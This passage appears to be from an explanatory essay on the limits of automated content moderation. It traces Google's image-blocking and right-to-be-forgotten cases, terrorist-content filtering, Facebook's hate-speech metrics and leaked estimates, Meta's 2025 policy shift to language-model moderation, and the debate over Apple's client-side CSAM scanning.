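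Google said Mosley wanted it to build a "censorship machine". Its best argument was that a filter cannot judge context, a limitation Content ID shares. The same photograph might be unlawful on a gossip site and lawful in an article about the court case. Google also relied on the European ban on general monitoring, which had defeated the order against Scarlet, and warned about what others would demand once the filter existed.

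Google's position was consistent with what it was doing about child abuse images. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google, Microsoft announce steps to block child porn* reported that Google's Peter Barron called those images "a case apart" because they were illegal everywhere. No further legal question remains when software matches an abuse image, but a match with one of Mosley's photographs still leaves the question of how the page is using it. Against Google's position, a court had already ruled on the pictures, and a journalist could write about the case without printing them.

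On November 6, 2013, twelve days before the announcement in London, a Paris court ordered Google to keep nine of the photographs out of its image results for five years. In January 2014 a Hamburg court ordered it to block six. Google said it would appeal. A year later a London judge, Mr Justice Mitting, refused to dismiss Mosley's British claim. He noted that both sides agreed Google could block individual pictures without disproportionate effort or expense, as it already did with child abuse images. Google and Mosley settled the cases in May 2015 on secret terms, so no higher court decided whether Google should have to block the pictures.

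### The right to be forgotten

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave search engines a much larger job in May 2014. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who had long since settled his debts, had complained that a search for his name led to 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to pay them. The court ruled that people could ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their own name if the information was inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. The engine could refuse if the public had a stronger interest in finding it. The page would stay online, and other searches could still lead to it.

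The court's adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, had warned against leaving such decisions to search engines. He expected them either to remove links automatically whenever somebody objected or to face "an unmanageable number of requests". In July 2014 a House of Lords committee called the ruling unworkable, partly because small search engines could not afford to consider each request. Google described the workload more mildly, calling the task "logistically complicated" because of the many languages and the need for careful review. It also complained that the court's tests were vague.

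About two weeks after the ruling, Google put a request form online, and about 12,000 people used it on the first day. By 2024 Google had received more than 1.5 million requests covering roughly 6 million links, and had removed about half of the links it had decided on. Human reviewers handle these requests, unlike most Content ID claims. Six million links in ten years is about 1,600 a day, which 34 people working eight-hour days could review if each link took ten minutes.

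Google managed the requests and did not grant them automatically, so neither half of Jääskinen's warning came true for it. Google now weighs privacy against the public interest for each link. This is very similar to investigating every complaint, which Judge Wilkinson said in his *Zeran* opinion that services could not do. However, Google is one of the richest companies in the world, and libel complaints might be harder to investigate. The Lords' concern about small search engines has had little testing, since Google handles the great majority of European searches.

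The free speech objection applies whatever the workload. The Lords committee also thought it wrong in principle for a private company to decide what the public should be able to find. A search engine risks regulatory action or a lawsuit if it refuses a request, but little more than complaints if it removes too much. The publisher has no part in the decision. In July 2014 Google removed links to several *Guardian* articles and restored some of them after the newspaper protested, but a less prominent publisher might never have noticed the removals. Google has refused to remove about half of the links it was asked to, which suggests that it does resist weak requests, though outsiders cannot check most of its decisions.

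Regulators also disagreed with Google about which countries a removal should cover. Since 2016 Google has used searchers' locations to hide a link from people in the country where the request came from, whichever version of Google they use. The experts in the Yahoo case had proposed a similar method. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that European law did not require Google to remove links worldwide.

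The claim that search engines could not block results for abuse images proved wrong, although the evidence that Google or Microsoft ever made it comes mainly from Cameron. It is unclear whether the blocks reduced the number of people who see such images. In the Mosley case, Google argued that it should not build the filter, so a working filter would not have proved it wrong. The prediction that right-to-be-forgotten requests would be unmanageable was wrong for Google, but it is unclear whether it was wrong for smaller search engines.

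## Social media moderation since 2016

In 2016, Facebook still learned of most rule-breaking posts from user reports. Section 230 protected it from most American lawsuits over the posts it missed, so pressure to look for them came from governments, advertisers and the public. Governments pressed hardest about Islamic State (IS, also called ISIS or Daesh), the armed group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria and used social networks to recruit. Some of its propaganda was easy to filter because supporters kept uploading the same official videos, but other posts were harder because their meaning depended on who wrote them and why.

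### Twitter and the "magic algorithm"

In February 2016, Twitter's *Combating Violent Extremism* announced that the company had suspended more than 125,000 accounts since mid-2015 for threatening or promoting terrorism. It said there was no "magic algorithm" for identifying terrorist content, so platforms had to make difficult judgements with little information. The Intercept's *Twitter Says There's No Magical Algorithm to Find Terrorists* (2016) took this to mean that no automated method could separate protected speech from violations of Twitter's rules. But Twitter's announcement also said the company was already using its spam-fighting tools to find accounts similar to those people had reported.

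Those tools soon found most of the terrorist accounts that Twitter suspended. In written testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement of Carlos Monje Jr*, Monje (2018) reported that their share grew from about a third at the start of 2015 to more than 90% in 2017. Suspensions rose from 67,069 in 2015 to 574,070 in 2017. Twitter suspended three-quarters of the accounts its tools flagged in 2017 before their first tweet, so the tools cannot have been judging what those accounts tweeted. Monje credited the tools with keeping recently suspended users from coming back. Email providers had similarly found that spam is often easier to recognise by its sender than by its words.

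Monje repeated that there was no magic algorithm, and this was still true. Twitter had no program that could read a tweet and reliably tell a recruiter from a journalist, but it could remove a great many recruiters without one.

The 90% is a share of the accounts Twitter suspended, so it leaves out terrorist accounts that nobody found. Other figures give some idea of the effect. Twitter (2017) reported that governments had complained about 80% fewer accounts in the first half of that year than in the previous six months. By 2019, Twitter was suspending 115,861 accounts in a six-month period, compared with 299,649 in the first half of 2017, and it believed that fewer accounts were promoting terrorism. Maura Conway and colleagues followed jihadist accounts in 2017 and found that Twitter was closing those of IS supporters much faster than those of other jihadists. This suggests that the effort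 against IS was working but was narrow.

Twitter had removed most of its problem with IS supporters, but many of them moved to smaller companies' platforms, especially the messaging app Telegram. British officials counted more than 400 platforms that IS supporters used in 2017, including 145 that they first used in the second half of the year.

### A shared list and a government filter

In June 2016 the Counter Extremism Project's *Digital Disruption* page was promoting a tool for finding known extremist images, videos and audio, designed by Hany Farid, who had helped develop PhotoDNA. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube built their own version and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. They pooled hashes rather than the videos themselves, so that each company could recognise a video another had identified.

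According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing roughly 329,000 different images, 79,000 videos and 200 documents. GIFCT had 39 members by then. TikTok and the AI company Anthropic joined that year, and X (formerly Twitter) left. Each company checks a matching upload against its own rules and decides what to do, so a match does not automatically delete anything.

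This lets a person notice that a clip comes from a news report, but the list itself is rarely checked. Members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, though nearly all of that feedback agreed with the entries. Some entries may be impossible to check, because a hash cannot be turned back into a picture and companies eventually delete the originals to comply with privacy laws.

Matching finds only known material, but in February 2018 the British government announced software for recognising new IS videos. ASI Data Science had built it with £600,000 of public money and trained it on more than 1,000 examples. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* stated that the software detected 94% of the group's videos with 99.995% accuracy, and that only 50 out of a million randomly chosen videos would need human review.

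In *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*, Channel 4 FactCheck got the Home Office and ASI to admit that the last claim was wrong. The 50 were only the false positives, and reviewers would have to check everything the software flagged to find them. If a million uploads included 100 IS videos, the software would flag 94 of them and 50 innocent ones, so reviewers would have to check 144 videos, and about a third of the flags would be mistakes. If there were only 10 IS videos, more than four-fifths of the flags would be mistakes. In both cases reviewers would check fewer than 150 videos out of a million, so the correction hardly weakens the case for using the tool.

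The choice of test videos was a bigger weakness. Most of a random million videos have nothing to do with Syria, and software can easily tell them from extremist propaganda. If 1,000 of them showed the Syrian war and included all 50 false positives, the error rate for war footage would be 5%, a thousand times the official rate. ASI's John Gibson said he did not know whether the software flagged such footage more often. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative site Bellingcat, had already lost videos of his own when YouTube's software mistook his research for extremism. He pointed out that investigators also need extremists' own videos, which can be evidence of crimes.

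### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) gives the company's account. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, which lasted about 17 minutes, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. By then, people had viewed it about 4,000 times and at least one had saved a copy.

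Facebook's software had not recognised the attack as it happened. Rosen, a Facebook vice president, explained that the software learned from thousands of examples and that there were very few videos like this one. It also had to tell a real shooting from a video game shown from the same point of view. Thousands of people broadcast such games, and if the software flagged them all, reviewers might overlook a real attack.

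Once Facebook had the video, it could look for copies, and in the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they were posted. The software stopped about 80% of the copies that Facebook found. The true catch rate was lower, because some copies were missed by both the software and the moderators. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported that some were still on Facebook a year later.

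Hash matching can catch copies with small changes, but people had filmed the video off television screens, recorded it from their computers, and cut it into new clips. Some were trying to evade the filter, while others just wanted to show the video to a friend. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It shared these versions through the industry database and began matching the soundtrack as well, which helped it find copies whose picture had changed too much. On YouTube, people were at one point trying to upload the video once a second, according to Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating*.

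Facebook made the job easier by banning every copy of the video, even a short extract in a news report or a post condemning the killer. Software then only had to recognise the video, without assessing how it was used. The ban also stopped people who had good reasons for showing it, though most of them could probably bear that restriction in this case.

Rosen rejected a proposal to delay live video by a few seconds or minutes, as television stations do. His first reason, that there were millions of broadcasts a day, is the familiar argument that people cannot review everything. His second and better reason was that a delay would also hold up viewers' reports and any call to the police. Facebook could instead restrict who was allowed to broadcast, and two months later it began suspending people from its live service for breaking its most serious rules.

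When a gunman livestreamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming site Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots. Copies still spread on other sites. Companies had become much faster at stopping broadcasts, but they had to search for matching uploads again if even one viewer saved a copy.

### Zuckerberg's forecast about hate speech

A copy of a banned video is banned no matter who posts it, but a racial slur may come from a bigot, a victim quoting one, or a member of the group who uses the word with friends. People also find these cases hard. In 2017, ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 posts for *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, and the company admitted that its reviewers had made the wrong decision on 22. Reporters had picked posts that looked like mistakes, so the overall error rate was presumably much lower.

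Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the Senate on April 10, 2018, that software was not yet ready to find hate speech. Quartz's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg says AI will detect hate speech* quotes him as "optimistic that over a five-to-10-year period" AI would understand the nuances of language well enough to flag posts accurately. Until then, he said, the error rate would be higher than he liked. He also told Congress that Facebook could never hire enough people to review everything, so it had to rely on AI.

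Some experts thought he was too hopeful. "AI is extremely far off from being able to understand social context and nuance," the law professor James Grimmelmann said in a report carried by NDTV. He added that even people struggled to tell hate speech from a parody of it.

Facebook's published figures soon seemed to show that the problem was nearly solved. One was the proactive rate, the share of removed posts that Facebook found before a user reported them. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gives this rate as 23.6% for hate speech in the last quarter of 2017. It rose to about 95% by the autumn of 2020 and over 97% a year later. Facebook credited the rise to new language models, including XLM-R, which worked in many languages.

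The company also began to publish prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating material. Facebook measures it by having people check the content in a sample of views. Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020) reported the first figure for hate speech, 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. By mid-2021 it was 5 in 10,000, and Statista's *Prevalence of hate speech violations on Facebook worldwide* gives 2 in 10,000 for the third quarter of 2023.

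### The leaked estimates

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to American regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. The documents included much lower numbers. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a memo estimating that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech people posted, and perhaps only 3%. The estimate for violence and incitement was 0.6%. A study of Afghanistan found that Facebook was acting on 0.23% of hate speech there.

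According to the AI Incident Database, staff had made these estimates by running the company's software on a sample of posts and having human moderators check the results. In 2019 a senior engineer had put the share at 2% and written that Facebook might never have a model that caught even a majority of harmful posts in sensitive areas. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. Facebook's own engineers were now saying in private that effective screening might be infeasible, while its executives told Congress and the public how well the software worked.

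A proactive rate above 90% and a removal rate below 10% can both be correct because the proactive rate, like YouTube's 98% for extremist videos, covers only removed posts. If users post 10,000 hateful messages, and software removes 485 of them and moderators remove 15 more after complaints, the proactive rate is 97% and the removal rate is 5%.

The proactive rate can even improve because moderation has become worse. The table compares that service with another that has identical software but handles many more complaints:

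| | Few complaints handled | Many complaints handled |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages posted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed by software first | 485 | 485 |
| Removed after a complaint | 15 | 1,570 |
| Still online | 9,500 | 7,945 |
| Proactive rate | 97% | 23.6% |
| Share removed | 5% | 20.6% |

Something like this happened to a limited extent. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reports that, according to the documents, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints around 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Both would have raised the proactive rate, but most of the improvement was real. Facebook removed about 1.6 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2017 and 22.1 million in the third quarter of 2020. Removals that began with a user's report stayed at a little over 1 million, while those that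 began with software rose from under 400,000 to about 21 million.

Many people misunderstood the proactive rate. Axios wrote that AI had stopped about 95% of "that hate speech", which a reader could easily take to mean all hate speech on the site. Zuckerberg made the same mistake in 2018. He correctly told the Senate that AI flagged 99% of the IS and al-Qaeda material that Facebook took down, but the next day he told the House that it could take down 99% of such material "in our system".

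Facebook replied to the leak in October. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked people to judge the company by prevalence instead. He said Facebook deleted a post automatically only when it was very confident, to avoid deleting posts that described or condemned abuse. When it was less confident, Facebook could show the post to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

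This is a reasonable defence, and it partly explains the low removal rate. Facebook had chosen to miss more hateful posts in order to delete fewer innocent ones. One leaked memo describes software set to delete posts only when 95% of its deletions should be correct. If a million posts included 1,000 hateful ones, software that caught 50 of them at that threshold would also delete two or three innocent posts. If a lower threshold caught 500 hateful posts but only half the deletions were correct, the software would also delete 500 innocent posts.

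The leaked figures also suggest that deletion explains very little of the fall in prevalence from 10 or 11 views in 10,000 to 5. If Facebook was deleting 5% of hate speech, and the deleted posts would have drawn about as many views as the others, prevalence without deletions would have been about 5.3 views in 10,000. Most of the fall must then have come from showing suspect posts to fewer people, changes in what people posted, or changes in measurement. Rosen attributed a significant part of the fall to better AI, which is plausible because Facebook also used AI to choose which posts to demote.

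Prevalence is also a flawed measure, because it is an average over all of Facebook and could fall while hate speech rose in a small country. In Myanmar, where hatred on Facebook had contributed to the violence that drove out the Rohingya minority in 2017, the company was claiming a proactive rate of 98% by 2021. People there could not tell from a worldwide average what was still online. In some countries Facebook did not even have a list of slurs in the local languages, according to Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*.

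### Masnick's three premises

That headline refers to an argument by Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder. In November 2019 he proposed that "content moderation at scale is impossible to do well", a play on the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting systems. He offered no formal proof but gave three reasons for thinking that moderation at scale would inevitably fall short.

His first premise is that moderation annoys the people it affects. They posted the material because they thought it belonged there, so they will usually disagree with its removal. He concedes that doing nothing would annoy even more people, since an unmoderated site soon fills with spam and abuse. The premise is true, but it matters less than it seems to. Nobody counts spammers' dislike of spam filters against the filters, and moderation should likewise be judged by how many of the annoyed people have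 a fair complaint.

The second premise is that moderation is subjective. Rules have to be simple enough to apply to millions of posts, so they leave little room for the context a good decision needs. Masnick had asked a conference of moderation specialists to decide eight cases, and they did not agree unanimously on any. In a reply to a reader, he recalled that Facebook's policy in its first few years had amounted to "Take down what we find icky", and that this policy did not last as the company grew.

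But unanimity is a demanding test, and organisers of such exercises tend to choose hard cases. Most of what platforms remove is much easier to judge. *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, which is on Masnick's side, cites a figure of about 1 million bots removed each day from Twitter, which had about 300 million users. If that is right, bots would have outnumbered people within a year had Twitter stopped removing them. Hardly anyone would dispute those removals, even if they disagreed about the eight cases.

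Masnick's third premise is that even a low error rate produces many mistakes at Facebook's scale. People were uploading 350 million photos a day, so if the company made the right decision on 99.9% of them, it would still be wrong 350,000 times a day. A journalist could always find some of these mistakes and ask why Facebook had not found them. The arithmetic is correct, but to judge whether screening is worthwhile, we also need to know how much it prevents.

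Together, the premises support Masnick's claim in a strict sense. He defines failure as frustrating very large groups of people and never matching anyone's idea of the proper level of moderation, and by that definition every large platform fails. He says this is no reason for platforms to give up or stop trying to improve. He was mainly warning politicians who expected perfection, and the warning was fair. But people often quote his slogan without the definition, which makes it sound like a claim that moderation does not work in practice.

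### Judging moderation as people judge courts

Courts, like content moderators, annoy the losing side, interpret vague rules and make mistakes. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. People appalled by this generally want better trials, and they ask whether the accused knew the charge, could answer it, and could appeal to somebody independent. Few conclude that justice is impossible to do well. Evelyn Douek takes a similar approach to online speech, accepting that there will be errors and asking which ones to prefer.

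EFF, which shares much of Masnick's pessimism, recommends procedures of this kind. It wants platforms to tell users which rule they broke and, except in emergencies, leave the post up until any appeal is over. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and handle complaints about them.

A large number of removals does not necessarily make appeals impossible. Facebook removed 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2020, or about 240,000 a day. If users appealed one removal in 20 and each appeal took ten minutes, 250 people working eight-hour days could decide them all, and Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers. Ten minutes is much longer than the few seconds moderators often get, though a court would spend far more time.

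The comparison with courts has limits. An appeal can help someone whose post was wrongly removed, but many people never file one, as with Content ID. It does nothing for the target of a threat that the software missed. A court also decides before it punishes, but if a platform left every post up during its appeal, a violent video would have days to spread. EFF itself says that appeals reduce the harm of mistakes but are not an adequate remedy.

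### Gillespie's objection to automation

Tarleton Gillespie's objection would remain even if error rates fell to almost nothing. In *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (2018), he argues that decisions about what is offensive or important "should not be automated, and perhaps cannot be". In many cases, he thinks, the only right answer is the one a particular community has debated and settled on. Communities keep changing their minds, but software trained on past decisions can only repeat them.

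He also points out that it matters who suffers from the errors. A nudity filter that mislabels an occasional baby photo is a nuisance, but one that makes more mistakes with black skin than with white skin is unjust, even if its overall error rate is low. Filters at the time often made both kinds of mistake. Twitter had bought a company that claimed its software could catch 99% of pornographic and violent images while wrongly flagging 7% of the others. At Facebook's volume, 7% would have been more than 24 million photos a day.

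Gillespie's argument is weak because the human review that software would replace bore little resemblance to a community debating its values. By his own account, most of the people making these decisions were contractors who spent seconds on each complaint and saw the post without its context. EFF adds that some earned as little as $6 a day and were traumatized by what they saw. Software could take over the worst of this work while people kept control of the rules and the disputed cases. That would meet much of his concern, but not all of it, because the software's output would determine which cases people dispute.

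### Meta's retreat in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Joel Kaplan, head of global affairs at Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that its software would no longer scan for every kind of violation. It would focus on illegal and very serious material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, Meta would wait until somebody reported a post. It would also require more confidence before removing content, and demote fewer posts.

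Kaplan gave an error rate as the reason. In December 2024, Meta removed millions of items a day, less than 1% of what people posted, and he thought that one or two out of every ten removals might have been mistakes. At only 1 million removals a day, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes a day. He did not explain how Meta had arrived at that error rate. Zuckerberg acknowledged in a video that under the new policy Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

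Politics also affected the decision. Donald Trump, who had long accused Meta of censoring conservatives, was about to return to the White House, and Zuckerberg called the election a "cultural tipping point". The same day, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it loosened its rules on hate speech, for example by allowing users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Some posts that would have counted as hate speech in 2024 no longer did, so prevalence figures from before and after the change are not fully comparable.

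The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, predicted that the changes could lead to at least 277 million more harmful posts a year. Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025 showed a smaller effect. Mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 6 or 7 views in 10,000 to 7 or 8, and that of violent and graphic content from 6 or 7 to about 9. Facebook removed 3.4 million pieces of hate speech, less than a sixth as many as in the third quarter of 2020.

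By the summer Meta was reporting that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. For the third quarter it reported that, worldwide, just over 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct. That is only a little better than the rate Kaplan had complained about, which suggests that Meta made fewer mistakes mostly because it removed less.

If these numbers are right, Meta cut a large amount of screening and its users saw only slightly more of the material it still banned. That would mean much of the earlier screening had achieved little, as the leaked estimates had implied. But outsiders cannot check the numbers, and an average is a poor measure of what happens to the people abusers single out. In a survey of about 7,000 users by the campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out, 72% said hatred aimed at vulnerable groups had increased. The respondents chose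 to take part, so they were probably more worried than most users.

### From contractors to language models

As Meta reduced automated screening of minor violations, it gave AI more responsibility for the rest. Older filters needed thousands of labelled examples of each kind of violation, which was why Facebook's software had failed on the Christchurch broadcast. A large language model can instead read the rule, the post and the conversation around it, and give a reason for its decision. When a company changes its rules, it can edit the model's instructions without labelling new examples.

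In January 2025 Meta said it had begun using language models as a second check before some removals. That May it reported that the models were outperforming human reviewers in some policy areas and taking harmless posts out of the reviewers' queues. Zuckerberg had estimated in 2018 that this would take five to ten years, so the ability he described arrived roughly on time, at least for some rules, and sooner than people would have expected from Grimmelmann's remark.

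Companies were cutting moderation jobs at the same time. A contractor in Barcelona laid off about 2,000 people in 2025 after Meta ended its contract, although the work reportedly moved to other sites. TikTok put several hundred British moderation jobs at risk that August, and said automated systems already made more than 85% of its removals. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years, as AI systems proved consistently better than its existing methods. It said the new systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams in early tests, with over 60% fewer errors. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals against account closures.

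Independent evidence is less encouraging. In 2025, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania gave the same sentences to seven AI moderation systems and found that they often disagreed about what was hateful, especially when the sentences concerned different groups. Whether a post is removed might therefore depend on which model the platform bought. Human moderators also disagree, but a company that uses one model for everything will repeat that model's mistakes across its platform.

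Automated enforcement also still makes serious mistakes in the areas where Meta kept it. In 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users who had lost their accounts after Meta wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, an accusation far more harmful than the loss of a post. These users had found the ordinary appeals process useless, and several got their accounts back only after reporters contacted the company.

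Twitter's claim about the "magic algorithm" was true only of perfect screening, since its software removed many IS accounts though it could not understand their posts. Masnick's claim is also true only of perfect screening, and he never claimed more than that. Whether software can screen hate speech well enough to be worth using is undecided. The leaked estimates are strong evidence that it could not do so by deletion alone in 2021, but Meta has not published comparable figures for the language models it uses now.

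## Encrypted messages and scanning without weakening security

WhatsApp and Signal cannot read their users' messages because they use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, and the company's servers carry only the scrambled version. With ordinary encryption, the company also holds a key, which is how Gmail can filter spam. Fingerprinting the scrambled data doesn't help, because the same photograph encrypted for two people produces two files with nothing in common. Many security experts therefore claim that nobody can screen end-to-end encrypted messages without weakening everyone's security.

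The usual proposal for scanning encrypted messages is client-side scanning, which checks material on the user's own device before encryption or after decryption. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) describes how it would work. A child-protection organisation supplies fingerprints of illegal images, and the company installs them on phones through ordinary software updates. The phone compares the user's pictures with the fingerprints and alerts the company if it finds a match. The company may then run a second check and have a person look before it tells the police.

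Volume is hardly a problem for this design, since every new user adds a phone that can do the scanning. But a phone has less computing power than a data centre, and it cannot compare millions of accounts with each other the way a spam filter does.

### Apple's proposal of August 2021

Apple was the first company to propose a concrete design. It planned to check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. iCloud Photos was not yet end-to-end encrypted, so Apple could have run PhotoDNA or something similar on its servers. It chose a more complicated system so that it would learn nothing about innocent pictures.

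The list would come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such images, and from similar organisations abroad. Apple would keep only fingerprints that organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently. It would then encrypt the list and build the same copy into the phone's operating system for every user worldwide.

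Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes how the phone would check a photograph before uploading it. A program called NeuralHash would calculate the photograph's fingerprint, which would stay the same if the picture were slightly cropped or resized. The phone would compare the fingerprint with the list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone. It would then upload the photograph with a "safety voucher", an encrypted package containing the fingerprint and a small copy of the picture. Apple could open a voucher only if its picture matched and the account had reached a threshold number of matches, initially 30.

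The threshold relied on a technique called secret sharing. With a threshold of two, the secret number can be the height at which a straight line crosses the edge of a graph, and each share is a point on that line. Two points are enough to draw the line and find the number, but one point is no help, because lines through it can cross the edge at any height. A threshold of 30 needs a more complicated curve that takes 30 points to determine. Each matching photograph would give Apple one point, and the secret number was the key to the matching vouchers. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches before the account reached the threshold.

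Once an account reached the threshold, Apple's servers would check the small copies with a second fingerprinting method. An Apple employee would then look at the copies and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

In a security review of the design, Apple (2021) reported testing NeuralHash on 100 million innocent photographs and finding three false matches. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, more than 30 times the rate it had measured. At the assumed rate, if a billion people each stored 10,000 photographs and a single match were enough to flag an account, about 10 million innocent people would be flagged. If flagging required 30 matches, even someone with 5 million photographs would average five false matches and have about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of being flagged. Apple promised to keep the risk for any account below one in a trillion.

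These odds assume that errors are independent. Someone whose photographs all look alike might collect false matches faster than average, and Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objects that Apple disclosed almost nothing about its test photographs. But the matches would still have had to pass a second fingerprint check and a human reviewer before the case reached the police, so accidental errors were probably not the system's main weakness. The system would also have missed new images, collections of fewer than 30 known images, and everything belonging to people who switched off iCloud Photos.

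### The case against scanning on the phone

*Bugs in our Pockets* has fourteen authors, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the public-key cryptography that secures the internet. The paper praises Apple for publishing its design and using some of the field's best engineers, but concludes that Apple had still not produced a secure system.

Part of their evidence is how easily people can defeat the fingerprinting. An early version of NeuralHash was already in iPhones, and outsiders took about two weeks to figure out how it worked. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made harmless pictures with the same fingerprints as different pictures, and released a tool for making more. An attacker could send these pictures to a victim or use them to swamp Apple's reviewers. Apple meant its second check to reject them. That check would run on Apple's servers,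 out of attackers' reach, and the security blog Educated Guesswork points out that Apple could replace it without changing the software on anyone's phone.

Evasion is harder to prevent. Abelson and colleagues cite experiments on similar fingerprints in which researchers altered 99.9% of images almost imperceptibly so that they no longer matched. Loosening the match to catch the altered copies would have flagged far too many innocent pictures for people to review. This shows only that a skilled offender can escape detection, and many offenders don't try. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases of child abuse material in 2020, although anyone sending it could have altered the files or used another service. Abelson and colleagues reply that nobody publishes proper figures on how many such reports lead to a conviction.

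Critics' strongest argument against scanning would apply even if the image fingerprints were perfect. Software that looks for abuse images can look for any other image if somebody changes its list, and a government could order a company to change it. Requiring two countries to agree on the list would not help much if they were allies such as Russia and Belarus. Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned company's data centres and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

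Apple's human review was a good safeguard against secret tampering. If someone added a picture of a protest to the list, Apple's reviewers would see a protest and report nobody, unless a government behind the tampering had also coerced them. Apple also promised to refuse any request to search for other material. That promise is less reassuring when a government acts openly, because Apple would have to break the law or leave the country to refuse a legal order.

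In 2009 China required new computers to come with Green Dam, which it presented as a pornography filter. The program also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer. Apple's design was far more careful, but both of the researchers' fears, a wider search and a new way for attackers to get in, had already come true with Green Dam.

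Screening on companies' own servers has also spread to new targets. Farid helped develop PhotoDNA for abuse images and later designed a similar tool for extremist ones. Abelson and colleagues think screening on phones is worse because a server can search only what people upload, while a phone also holds notes and pictures they never meant to share. They found no design that would substantially help the police without putting law-abiding people at undue risk.

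### Apple's withdrawal

Apple delayed the launch of its CSAM detection after the attacks on NeuralHash. It dropped the plan in December 2022, on the same day it announced end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," it said in a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022).

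Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, when a campaign group called the Heat Initiative pressed it to do more. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that the system was "not practically possible" to build without endangering users' security and privacy, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) lists his main worries as new openings for data thieves, a path to bulk surveillance, and pressure to search other encrypted messages. Apple had tried to answer largely the same objections two years earlier.

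Apple had a commercial reason to say that nobody could make scanning safe, since it sells its phones partly on privacy. Encryption can also save a company money, because it does not need moderators for messages it cannot read. But Apple's claim is more credible than those of companies that never tried, because Apple first spent heavily on trying to make scanning safe. Similarly, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University built a prototype for finding abuse images in encrypted messages, then warned in 2021 that governments could easily use such a system for censorship.

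Apple kept one kind of scanning on the phone, a feature called Communication Safety that checks pictures a child sends or receives for nudity and warns the child without telling Apple. Software on the phone can therefore screen encrypted messages quite easily. The argument is mostly about whether it should report the phone's owner to someone else.

### Experts who thought it could be safe

Child-protection groups object that encryption also protects people who trade images of child sexual abuse, and that each copy harms the victim again. The Internet Watch Foundation wrote in November 2025 that the technology for matching known images was effective, already in use and compatible with privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

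Some technical experts agreed. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior specialists at the British intelligence agency GCHQ and its cybersecurity centre, wrote that they had found no reason client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. They suggested that several child-protection groups around the world should jointly control the list, much as Apple had planned. They accepted that more research was needed. GCHQ intercepts communications, which is a reason for caution about their view but does not prove them wrong.

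The two camps mean different things by "secure". One means that only the sender and recipient may learn anything about a message, while the other applies that rule only to lawful messages, which is roughly the standard Apple set itself in 2021. A scanner that made no mistakes and that nobody could tamper with would meet the second standard but not the first.

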